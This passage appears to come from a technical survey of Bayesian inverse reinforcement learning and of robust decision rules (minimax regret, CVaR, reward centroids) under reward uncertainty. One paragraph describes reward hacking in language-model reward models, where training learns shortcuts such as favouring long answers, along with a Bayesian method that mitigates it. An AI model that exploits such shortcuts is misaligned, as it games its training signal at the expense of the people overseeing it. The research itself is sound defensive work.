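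In the depot example, suppose a driver with β = 1/2 wrongly believes that b always takes her to X. She takes a 49% of the time and b 49% of the time. A learner that assumes she knows the real probabilities will conclude that Y has the same reward as X. If the learner starts with two equally likely candidates, R1 and a reward of 11 at both X and Y, then after 20 trips it will typically put the odds against R1 at about 170 to 1, and more data makes the mistake worse.

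A rough model of the demonstrator's bias often sufficed. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better than one that ignored short-sightedness.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour, provided the learner has a precise model of the bias. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward she had, so her behaviour revealed almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, which cut the learner's uncertainty roughly in half. Chan and colleagues tested this benefit only in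 simulation.

Even with a correct model of how people choose, a learner can infer the wrong reward if it is mistaken about which options they had or what they could see. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can be catastrophic. For example, a driver who has never heard of the road to X may seem to dislike X. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) study records that leave out something the decision-maker saw, such as a sign that a patient is getting worse. Their algorithm estimates how much information may be missing, and they tested it on navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and real intensive care data.

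## Probability distributions over reward functions

A feasible set sorts reward functions into possible and impossible ones. A learner can instead give each candidate a probability and revise it as evidence arrives. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to do this for demonstrations. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions chosen before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour D under each reward function. Multiplying the two, and dividing by P(D) so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the posterior:

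P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

For the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir use the Boltzmann model and assume that the demonstrator's policy doesn't change over time. The probabilities of separate choices then multiply:

P(D | R) = ∏ᵢ exp(βQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ*(sᵢ, a′)).

Suppose the driver's reward is either R1 or R2, with even prior odds, and β = 1/2. The table shows the posterior after one trip.

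| Observed action | Probability under R1 | Probability under R2 | Posterior probability of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 79.8% | 9.0% | 0.90 |
| b | 17.8% | 24.5% | 0.42 |
| c | 2.4% | 66.5% | 0.035 |

Each trip multiplies the odds on R1 by a fixed factor: 8.9 for a, 0.73 for b and 0.036 for c. Trips by a, b and a raise the odds to 57 to 1, and one trip by c then cuts them to about 2 to 1.

The denominator in the likelihood differs between reward functions, so the learner can't ignore it. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior replaces all the denominators with a single constant, which favours reward functions with large values. At the depot, that formula would raise the probability of R1 to 0.95 after a trip by b, although b is more likely under R2. A trip by c would leave the probability unchanged, because c returns 4 under both reward functions. Later papers keep the separate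 denominators.

### Sampling rewards

With two candidates, the calculation takes one line. With an unknown payment in each of 100 states, there is usually no formula for the posterior, so the learner draws samples from it. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk over a grid of reward functions. It starts at a random reward function and finds the optimal policy. At each step it picks a neighbouring reward function and checks whether the current policy is still optimal there. If not, it updates the policy. It then moves to the neighbour with probability

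min(1, posterior of the neighbour / posterior of the current reward).

P(D) cancels in this ratio. In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability.

Most of the computation goes into the likelihood, which depends on Q*, so each proposed reward function requires solving a new planning problem. PolicyWalk reduces this computation by starting from the previous policy, which usually needs only a few changes, but it still has to evaluate a policy at every step.

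Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a flat prior, the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of states N, provided that the largest reward shrinks as 1/N. They argue that this condition loses no generality because rescaling rewards doesn't change the best policy. But rescaling changes the likelihood unless β rises to compensate, and raising β makes their bound grow exponentially with N.

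Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on randomly generated decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states, using two imperfect demonstrators. One was still learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The posterior mean was closer to the true reward than the output of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and led to better policies. They also show that Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to picking the single most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards near zero. That single reward may be a poor summary of the posterior when the posterior has several peaks.

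### What the data never change

The previous section noted that no data can change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. For two reward functions that give the same probability to all possible behaviour, this follows from Bayes' rule, because the likelihoods cancel:

P(R | D) / P(R′ | D) = P(R) / P(R′).

Suppose the learner gives R1 a prior probability of 0.4, the version with 13 and 3 for b a probability of 0.1, and R2 the remaining 0.5. After one trip by a, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. After a thousand trips by a driver with reward R1, they are 0.8, 0.2 and practically 0, with the first two still in their prior ratio of 4 to 1.

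Those odds can determine the best choice when conditions change. After the roadworks from the earlier sections, b returns 10.4 under R1 and 12 under the 13-and-3 version, compared with 11 for a. Averaged over the posterior, b has the higher return if the 13-and-3 version has a probability above 37.5%, and the thousand trips don't affect whether it does.

*Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) maps reward functions that lead to the same behaviour, and therefore have equal likelihoods, to a single point. Its search can then treat them as one, which saves computation but does not determine which of them to choose.

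Statisticians have studied this problem in other fields. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves that, in the limit, the data determine a region of possible values and the prior determines the probabilities within it. In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020) use a single prior for the part that data can revise and allow every possible prior for the part that data can't. They then report the lowest and highest posterior probabilities that result.

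Suppose that at the depot R2 has prior probability 0.5, and R1 and the 13-and-3 version share the other 0.5. After one trip by a, the probability that a is the best action under the old odds is 0.90, however that 0.5 is split. The probability that b will be better than a after the roadworks depends on the split and can be anywhere from 0.10 to 1. When Giacomini and Kitagawa applied their method to a standard model of monetary policy, every 90% range for the effects they studied included zero. With the weakest assumptions, the conclusions of an ordinary Bayesian analysis came largely from the prior.

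### Choosing a prior

Ramachandran and Amir suggest matching the prior to the problem. A Gaussian or Laplace prior suits processes where most states have rewards near zero. A Beta prior with peaks at both ends suits a task with a few valuable goals. For adventure games, they used the Ising model, a prior from physics that links the rewards of neighbouring states. It gave smaller errors than uniform or Gaussian priors.

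Without such knowledge, a flat prior is still not a neutral choice, because it is flat in only one description of the reward. The table gives the prior probability that each action is best at the depot when every unknown number is independent and equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 16.

| Flat prior over | a best | b best | c best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward for each action | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
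| A payment at each place | 33.3% | 25.0% | 41.7% |
| A reward for each transition | 35.4% | 29.2% | 35.4% |

Action b does worse in the last two rows because its return is an average of two numbers, which is less often extreme than a single number.

Curved changes of description have larger effects. Suppose the driver chooses between two trips, with β = 1/2, and the learner knows nothing about the gap in their returns. A flat prior on the gap from −16 to 16 implies a 63% chance that she makes the same choice more than 95% of the time. A flat prior on her choice probability makes that chance 10%. In general, if φ is a function of θ, then

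density of θ = density of φ × |dφ/dθ|,

so a density that is flat in one is flat in the other only if the slope is constant. Enough data will overwhelm this difference, since her choices reveal the gap. They can't do the same for equivalent rewards. The centre of a feasible set, which *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses as a representative, is also an average, so it too depends on how one describes the rewards.

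Some methods deliberately rely on the prior. Reward models for language models often learn shortcuts, such as favouring long answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward as a sum of non-negative factors and uses a prior that pushes most of them towards zero. In the paper's experiments, this made the reward harder to exploit. The prior helps if a shortcut needs extra factors, but it could favour the shortcut if the better answer is also longer in every comparison, because length alone might be the simplest explanation.

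### A written reward as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward function normally has particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written function R̃, the proxy, as evidence about the intended function R*. They assume that the engineer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that scores well under R*:

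P(R̃ | R*) ∝ exp(β J_R*(π_R̃)),

where π_R̃ is the policy that the agent follows in training when its reward is R̃.

Suppose the van's owner can write either R1 or R2 for a program that maximises whichever reward it is given. If R1 is the intended reward, writing R1 earns 11 and writing R2 earns 4. With β = 1/2, the owner writes R1 97% of the time. If R2 is intended, writing R1 earns 0 and writing R2 earns 4, so the owner writes R1 by mistake 12% of the time. Seeing that the owner wrote R1 therefore raises the probability that R1 is intended from 0.5 to 0.89, slightly lower than the probability after seeing the driver take a once.

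The method is most useful for situations that the engineer didn't consider. Suppose the owner tests the program while the road for b is closed, and writes 11 for X, 4 for Z and 0 for Y. The van can't reach Y during the test, so the owner would be just as likely to write this proxy if Y were really worth 5 or −100. Inverse reward design therefore leaves the probabilities for Y's value the same as in the prior, while a program that took the proxy literally would assign Y a value of 0.

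The calculation is harder than for demonstrations. To normalise the probability, the learner has to sum exp(βJ) over every proxy the engineer might have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. In the first, the learner sums over a limited sample of proxies. In the second, it works out how the agent would behave in training under the written proxy, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the proxies and the candidate true rewards need not come from the same set, so an engineer can write a simple proxy even if the intended reward is complicated.

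To test the idea, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built grid maps in which a robot must reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten. In the simpler tests, the robot had a separate sensor reading for each kind of terrain. In the harder ones, it received only 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, with no separate indicator for lava. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered lava.

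Robots that used the posterior entered lava far less often than robots that took the proxy literally. Both kinds did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target, which misled the literal robots. The robots that used the posterior had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels with a reward that was linear in the raw readings, which made the reward and its uncertainty harder to infer. The results depend on cautious planning as well as inference, since these robots judged each cell by its worst reward among the posterior samples. They would therefore also avoid unfamiliar things that were valuable, such as a pot of gold. The experiments involved no human designers, and the model treats designers' mistakes as random, whereas real designers may repeat the same mistake.

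The same reasoning works with demonstrations. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) note that methods that fit a single best reward leave the weight for unseen terrain at its initial value. They instead calculate a posterior over a grid of weights. Their flat prior excludes rewards that are the same for every terrain, since these make any behaviour optimal. With whole-number payments from 0 to 16 at the depot, this would remove 17 of 4,913 candidates. The exclusion hardly matters under the Boltzmann likelihood, because a driver with a constant reward would choose each action a third of the time, and a few dozen trips would usually rule that out.

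### Avoiding repeated planning

It is much easier to calculate a reward from Q-values than the other way round. Given Q*, one step gives

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE[maxₐ′ Q*(S′, a′)],

while finding Q* from R means solving the whole process. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore runs its random walk over Q-values and calculates the rewards from them. Its algorithm, ValueWalk, scales better than PolicyWalk and also works in continuous spaces, but it still needs many samples.

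Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, until the distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) combine this with Q-values in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL). Its neural network gives a mean and standard deviation for each Q-value, and the correlations between Q-values. The correlations are essential because adding a constant to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the demonstrator's choices. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it by a Gaussian with a similar mean and variance. It also approximates the choice probabilities.

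Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with an earlier variational method, AVRIL, on 100 random grids of 64 cells. Each learner received five demonstrations of five steps each, and 5,000 samples from ValueWalk served as the reference posterior. Policy returns are scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Distance from reference posterior | Return of policy based on posterior mean |
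|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 0 | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 0.49 | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 1.70 | −22.2 |

AVRIL is overconfident because it ties the rewards to a single estimate of the Q-values, which leaves out most of the uncertainty about the best policy. QVIRL's 90.1% coverage does not by itself show that it learned from the demonstrations. The rewards were drawn from a Gaussian, so a learner that ignored the demonstrations and returned the correct Gaussian prior would also cover 90% of the true rewards. The distances and returns are better evidence of learning.

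QVIRL also works from raw images. With 20 demonstrations per game, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, while a strong method that gives no posterior scored 20.0 and 740. These games are too large to compute a reference posterior, so nobody knows how accurate QVIRL's uncertainty is there. In continuous environments, the user must set the weight of the prior relative to the data by hand, and that weight affects how wide the posterior is.

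### A posterior over a language model's objective

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian inference to estimate what training has made a language model pursue. They first trained models to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, so that they knew the true reward. For each prompt, they took one continuation from the trained model and one from the original model. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, θ · φ, where φ comes from the model's internal representation of the text. Their Bradley–Terry likelihood treats the trained model's continuation as the preferred one in each pair, and their prior on each weight is a Gaussian centred on zero.

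Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured the posterior's size by the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, which falls as the posterior narrows. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, this value was −897 after five rounds and −196 after a single round. Accuracy on pairs was nearly the same, at 75.2% with five rounds and 76.0% with one. They interpret the lower log-determinant as evidence that the procedure removes ambiguity about the reward.

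The size of the drop depends partly on the number of weights, because the log-determinant adds up the logarithms of all their variances. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's internal state, a drop of 701 means that the typical variance fell by 29%. Llama-3.1-8B reached −1,285, which Bou and colleagues count as tighter, but its internal state has 4,096 numbers, so its posterior is wider per weight than the smaller model's.

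Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in five rounds, because the likelihoods multiply. The gap between −196 and −897 must therefore come from a difference in the amount of data, or from the approximation and how long the optimiser ran.

The approximation itself can make ambiguity seem to vanish. Bou and colleagues use a mean-field Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent of one another. Suppose a reward has two weights, each with prior variance 1, and the two features are always equal in the data. The data can then reveal the sum of the weights but nothing about their difference. After 99 observations of the sum, each with noise of variance 1, the results are:

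| | Variance of each weight | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 | 2 |
| Exact posterior | 0.50 | 2 |
| Mean-field approximation | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The mean-field posterior keeps shrinking as data arrive, even in the direction about which the data contain no information. A simple check for this is to duplicate a feature and see whether the posterior variance of the difference between the two copies' weights stays at its prior value.

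Assuming that reward is linear in fixed features also removes ambiguity before the learner sees any data. Suppose the only feature is whether the van reaches X, so every candidate reward function assigns w to X and 0 to everywhere else. If the driver's reward is R1, the posterior settles at w = 6.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 after 10,000 trips. The learner is then nearly certain about w, but it is also certain that Y and Z are equally good, when the driver in fact prefers Y by 1. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form is restrictive and that weak features can hide the structure of a task.

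They also report that the variance of a text's reward rises with its distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989, and conclude that the method can recognise unfamiliar text. With a linear reward and independent weights, however, that variance is Σᵢ σᵢ²φᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of weight i and φᵢ is the text's value for feature i. This sum grows with the features' distance from their average for almost any training data, so the high correlation is mostly a consequence of the formula. The variance may still be useful as a warning, and it did pick out texts with irrelevant inserted keywords much better than a toxicity score did.

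Training on the inferred reward provides better evidence. Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the posterior mean from each round. With the first round's reward, the model learned to produce nonsensical fragments without toxic words. With the rewards from later rounds, its text stayed coherent and toxicity fell about as much as it did under the true classifier. The later rewards were clearly more useful, but they were also inferred from more pairs, so a better estimate of the mean could explain the improvement without any change in the posterior's width. Training on a single best-fitting reward, estimated from all the pairs at once, would help separate the two explanations.

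## Choosing a policy while the reward stays unknown

Choosing a policy from a posterior over rewards also requires a decision rule. Suppose the driver can learn nothing more before she sets out, and considers R1 and R2 equally likely. Three common rules then lead to three different actions.

| Action | Return under R1 | Return under R2 | Expected return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
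| a | 11 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 4 |
| b | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

If she maximises her expected return, she takes a. If she follows the maximin rule, which makes her worst return as high as possible, she takes c. If she follows the minimax regret rule, which makes her largest regret as small as possible, she takes b. Her regret is then 3 if R1 is true (8 instead of 11) and 2 if R2 is true (2 instead of 4).

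### Planning for the mean reward

Maximising expected return over a distribution of rewards is ordinary planning. Write pᵢ for the probability of candidate Rᵢ. The occupancy measure η_π depends on the policy and the dynamics, but not on which candidate is true, so

Σᵢ pᵢ J_Rᵢ(π) = Σᵢ pᵢ (η_π · Rᵢ) = η_π · (Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ) = J_R̄(π),

where R̄ is the mean of the candidates. With even odds, R̄ pays 5.5 at X, 4.5 at Y and 4 at Z, which gives the expected returns in the table. An agent can therefore replace a posterior over any number of reward functions with a single function and solve one MDP.

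*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proves the same for average regret. A policy's average regret is the average of the best attainable returns minus the policy's average return, and only the second term depends on the policy. The average regrets of a, b and c are 2, 2.5 and 3.5. So the driver makes the same choice whether she averages returns or regrets, although comparing worst returns leads to a different choice than comparing largest regrets.

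Planning for the mean reward can also hedge, by choosing an action that isn't the best under either candidate reward. If R1 has a probability of 0.38, a driver who plans for the single most probable reward takes c and gets 4. Under the mean reward, a returns 4.18, b returns 4.28 and c returns 4, so a driver who plans for the mean takes b.

The derivation assumes that the dynamics are the same under every candidate and that the agent gets no evidence about the reward while acting. The rule's main weakness is that it ignores spread. A certain return of 5.5 counts the same as even odds of 11 and 0, and repetition doesn't average out the risk, as with the hundred trips in the first section. The choice can also depend heavily on the prior. At the depot, a is best if the probability of R1 is above 0.4, b if it is between 1/3 and 0.4, and c if it is below 1/3.

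A defender can reply that any aversion to bad outcomes belongs in the reward function. If R1 already assigns low values to outcomes people dread, adding more caution counts that aversion twice. This argument holds within each candidate reward function, but it doesn't establish how much a unit of R1 is worth in units of R2.

### Worst returns and largest regrets

Maximin needs no probabilities. It selects c, which gives the driver 4 whichever candidate is true, because no other policy guarantees as much. Regan and Boutilier object that the rule is too conservative, because it penalizes a policy for a low return even when no other policy would have done better. Suppose the driver adds a third candidate, under which every place has a reward of −10. The worst return of every action is now −10, so maximin no longer distinguishes between them. Each action's maximum regret is unchanged, because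 all actions do equally well under the new candidate.

An agent can also accept a lower worst-case return in exchange for better ordinary performance. Xu and Mannor showed in 2006 how to compute the whole set of efficient compromises when only the rewards are uncertain. At the depot, with even odds, switching from a to b lowers the expected return by 0.5 and raises the worst return by 2. Switching from b to c lowers the expected return by 1 and raises the worst return by another 2.

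Minimax regret instead guarantees a limit on how much better any other policy could have done, whichever candidate is true. For b, that limit is 3. The driver can lower it, in expectation, by randomising. If she takes b with probability q and a otherwise, her expected regret is 3q under R1 and 4(1 − q) + 2q under R2. Both equal 2.4 at q = 0.8, and no other mixture has a lower worst case. The same mixture maximises expected return for a driver who gives R1 a probability of 0.4, where a and b are tied. Minimax regret therefore leads to the same behaviour as a prior an adversary chose to make the decision as hard as possible.

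According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), the minimax regret policy for medical treatment likewise randomises whenever the data are consistent with a treatment either helping or harming. If it could help by up to 6 or harm by up to 2, treating 75% of patients limits the average regret to 1.5 either way. With a hundred patients, this is an average across people, some treated and some not, but for a driver making one trip, the figure of 2.4 holds only until she draws her action. After that, she is taking either a, with a regret of up to 4, or b, with a regret of up to 3.

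Another drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody takes can change the choice. Suppose a fourth action, d, returns 0 under R1 and 10 under R2. The largest regrets of a, b, c and d are then 10, 8, 7 and 11. Adding d therefore changes the driver's choice among single actions from b to c.

### A common scale for the candidates

Multiplying R2 by 10 changes no preference within R2. The returns under it become 0, 20 and 40, in the same order and with the same relative gaps. Adding 10 to every payment in R2 changes no preference within it either. Yet these changes affect what the driver should do when she is unsure between R1 and R2:

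| Change to R2 | Best expected return | Best worst return | Smallest largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a | c | b |
| Multiplied by 10 | c | b | c |
| 10 added to every payment | a | a | b |

Rescaling one candidate reward can change which policy any of the three rules selects, and adding a constant to it can also change the maximin choice. Knowing only how each candidate ranks policies is therefore not enough to apply the rules.

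Sometimes the subject matter supplies a common scale. If R1 and R2 both estimate profit in pounds, their units already match. More generally, two outcomes that each have the same value under every candidate are enough to set the scale. If staying at home is worth 0 and a trip to Z is worth 4 under every candidate, then multiplying R2 by 10 produces a different hypothesis, because it makes the trip worth 40.

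A demonstrator's mistakes can also reveal the scale of the reward. With β = 1/2, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes c 66.5% of the time under R2 and more than 99.99% under ten times R2, so an observer can tell the two apart from the driver's choices. This works only if β is the same under both hypotheses.

Without such evidence, a program can put each candidate on a standard scale. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* sets a person's lowest reward to 0 and highest to 1, which is harmless when there is only one reward function to find. Rescaling several candidates separately assumes that the distance from worst to best is equally important under each. At the depot with even odds, this rescaling gives average returns of 0.5, 0.54 and 0.5 for a, b and c, so the driver takes b. If a new road led to a place worth −59 under R1 and 0 under R2, nobody would go there, but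 it would stretch the range of R1 and so shrink the rescaled differences between the other places. The averages would become 0.5, 0.73 and 0.95, and the driver would take c.

The zero level can also matter when interpreting advice. *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) considers users who say which outcome made them choose an action. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1% chance of winning 101, and the program treats the outcome with the largest product of probability and value as the decisive one. Winning is then decisive, with a product of 1 against −0.99 for losing. Adding 101 to every value changes no decision, but it makes losing decisive, with a product of 99 against 2.01 for winning. Benavent and Zanuttini avoid this by measuring every value relative to that of the worst state.

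### Computing minimax regret

Minimax regret is easy to compute when there are only a few candidate reward functions. The agent finds the best return under each candidate, then solves one linear program for the occupancy measure whose maximum regret is smallest. The problem becomes hard when the candidates fill a polytope. If each of 50 state-action pairs has a reward in its own interval, the polytope has 2⁵⁰ corners, more than a quadrillion.

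Regan and Boutilier write the problem as

min over f, max over r and g, of r · g − r · f,

where f is the agent's occupancy measure. An adversary picks the reward function r and the policy g that would have been best for it. Their algorithm, constraint generation, avoids listing every reward function by alternating between two steps. A master problem finds the best policy against the adversary's choices found so far. A subproblem then looks for the reward function that gives this policy the most regret, and adds it to the list.

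In the depot example, suppose the algorithm starts with c and an empty list of reward functions. Solving the subproblem gives R1, under which c has a regret of 7. Solving the master problem against R1 alone gives a, which has no regret. The next subproblem gives R2, under which a has a regret of 4. Solving the master problem against both R1 and R2 gives a mixture of b and a, with a regret of 2.4. No reward function gives this mixture a higher regret, so the algorithm stops.

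The subproblem takes most of the computing time because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action. Unlike ordinary planning, it can't be split into separate steps, since the adversary could then choose a different reward function at each step. Allowing fractional values for the yes-or-no variables makes the subproblem much faster to solve. In randomly generated processes, this changed the minimax regret by well under 10% on average. The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

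Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study lists of processes that can differ in transition probabilities as well as rewards. They allow only deterministic policies, and prove that finding even a single policy that minimizes the largest regret is NP-hard. They also use an exact search to find this minimum and compare it with the result of planning for the average process. In three versions of a machine-maintenance task in which only the costs were uncertain, planning for the average process gave a largest regret 5% to 8% above the minimum. In a taxi task with uncertain passenger reliability, it gave almost three times the minimum. The maintenance results suggest that planning with the mean reward can be a reasonable shortcut even when the goal is to limit regret, though they come from a single type of task.

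Lutz and colleagues were mainly interested in the case where the true process becomes known just before the run, but there is time to prepare only a few policies. Adding a second policy reduced regret the most on every benchmark, and on two of them it removed regret entirely. At the depot, a driver who has prepared both a and c has no regret under either candidate.

### Undominated policies

Most policies aren't worth considering under any reward in the feasible set. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) keeps only those that are optimal for at least one feasible reward. When the set contains just R1 and R2, this rule excludes b, which is part of the minimax regret policy. It includes b once the set also contains every weighted average of R1 and R2. Adding the averages doesn't change any policy's largest regret, because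 regret is a convex function of the reward and therefore reaches its maximum at R1 or R2. Being able to include policies like b without changing the largest regret is one reason these methods assume a convex set of rewards.

The adversary's policy g is always optimal for some reward, so we only need to search the undominated policies for it. For each one, an ordinary linear program, without the yes-or-no variables, finds the reward under which the agent would most regret not having followed that policy. The agent's own policy can also be a mixture of undominated policies.

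Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, find these policies using the inequalities of Ng and Russell, which describe the region of rewards where a given policy is optimal. The algorithm finds the optimal policy for one reward, computes the boundaries of that policy's region, and crosses each boundary into the next region. Along the line between R1 and R2, it would start at R1 with a, cross into the region of b where the weight on R1 falls to 0.4, and cross into the region of c at 1/3. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of undominated policies, and it was orders of magnitude faster than its predecessor, which compared each new policy with all those already found.

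There may still be too many undominated policies to list. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier report that the number is generally so large that it cancels the advantage of listing them. They therefore keep a partial list, adding and removing policies as they learn more about the reward. Their 2010 results suggest that a small subset is often enough to approximate minimax regret closely.

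### Caution about the tail of the posterior

Maximin gives a very improbable reward function as much influence as a likely one. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) instead lets the user choose how much weight to give the bad end of the posterior. Its method, BROIL, measures that end by the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst 1 − α of the posterior. With α = 0.95, that is the worst 5%. Value at risk is a simpler measure, but it is NP-hard to optimise. It also gives only the return at the edge of this tail, so it doesn't distinguish a 4% chance of losing 10 from a 4% chance of losing 10,000.

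BROIL maximises

λ · (expected return) + (1 − λ) · CVaR.

For the depot with even odds and α = 0.5, the worst half of the posterior is R2, so CVaR is the return under R2. With λ = 1 the driver takes a, and with λ = 0 she takes c. With λ = 0.75, a, b and c score 4.125, 4.25 and 4, so she takes b.

CVaR can be written as a maximum over a threshold σ:

CVaR = max over σ of σ − E[max(0, σ − J_R(π))] / (1 − α).

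For a finite sample of reward functions, this turns the problem into a linear program over σ and the occupancy measure. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) optimizes the same objective with reinforcement learning.

In one test, an agent decided when to replace parts of an ageing machine when the owner knew only a distribution of costs. The policy for the mean reward never replaced anything, because waiting was cheaper on average. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, the agent always replaced parts in the oldest state and sometimes replaced them in the two states before it. Intermediate values of λ reduced expected return slightly and made the worst outcomes much better. However, Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions, so the worst 1% contained only 20.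 The cautious policy depends on those 20, which come from the part of the prior that people usually know least about.

A second test showed that what counts as cautious depends on the quantity being measured. A demonstrator crossed a grid using only white cells, and the agent had to act in a corner where the short way out led through red ones. When BROIL applied CVaR to the agent's return, the most cautious policy took a shortcut through a red cell, because under some rewards in the posterior white cells were almost as bad. When it applied CVaR to the agent's return minus the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red altogether. An advantage of the second version is that adding a constant to a candidate reward's returns doesn't affect it, though multiplying the candidate by a constant still does. Brown and colleagues report that BROIL did better than two earlier methods, but they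 compared the policies on the posterior that BROIL had optimised, so the result doesn't show how the policies would perform under a true reward.

### Averaging over a feasible set

An agent with a feasible set instead of a posterior can still plan for an average, but it first has to choose what to average over. Feasible sets are unbounded, so every policy's worst regret is infinite, and a flat average over the whole set doesn't exist. Researchers therefore usually restrict each reward to an interval such as −1 to 1, so the candidates fill a cube. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that this choice favours some policies over others, as two of the flat priors in the previous section did.

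The paper replaces the cube with a set of rewards that limits the optimal value of each state and how far each action falls short of the best one. With suitable limits, every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share of the rewards in this set. The average reward over the feasible part of the set, called the reward centroid, has a simple formula for each behavioural model. The table leaves out rescaling, which doesn't affect the best policy.

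| Model of the demonstrator | Centroid for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if the demonstrator takes a in s, 0 if she takes another action |
| Maximum causal entropy | log π(a given s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log of π(a given s) divided by the probability of her most likely action in s |

For a driver who always takes a, the centroid is 1 for a and 0 for b and c. For the noisy driver from earlier sections, the Boltzmann formula gives 0, −1.5 and −3.5 for a, b and c. The gaps between these values are R1's gaps multiplied by β. If the behavioural model is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward.

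Estimating the centroid takes little data and doesn't require sampling from a posterior. If the demonstrator is optimal, the learner only has to see every state the demonstrator visits. With 100 of these states, each appearing in at least 5% of trajectories, about 150 trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% confidence.

The centroid was designed for use in new environments, but it is less convincing there because it attaches reward to actions rather than places. In the paper's simulations, the new environment reversed the direction of every movement, and the resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrated actions. The equal shares may also no longer hold once the dynamics change.

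Even when rewards are attached to places, we still have to choose the set of possible rewards. Suppose a driver always takes a, and each payment is between 0 and 16. The average payments are then 12 at X and 6 at both Y and Z, so if the road to X closes, she is indifferent between Y and Z. If the limit for Z had been 8, Y would have had the higher average, although her behaviour gives no evidence about which of the two pays more.

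### Questions that reduce regret

If the driver can ask a few questions before she commits, the choice of rule also affects which questions are worth asking. Suppose she knows that X pays between 0 and 11, Y pays between 4 and 5, and Z pays exactly 4. Her minimax regret is about 2.5. If she learns that X pays at least 5.5, action a is certainly the best and her regret falls to zero, even though X could still pay anything from 5.5 to 11. If she learns instead that X pays less than 5.5, her minimax regret falls to about 1.1.

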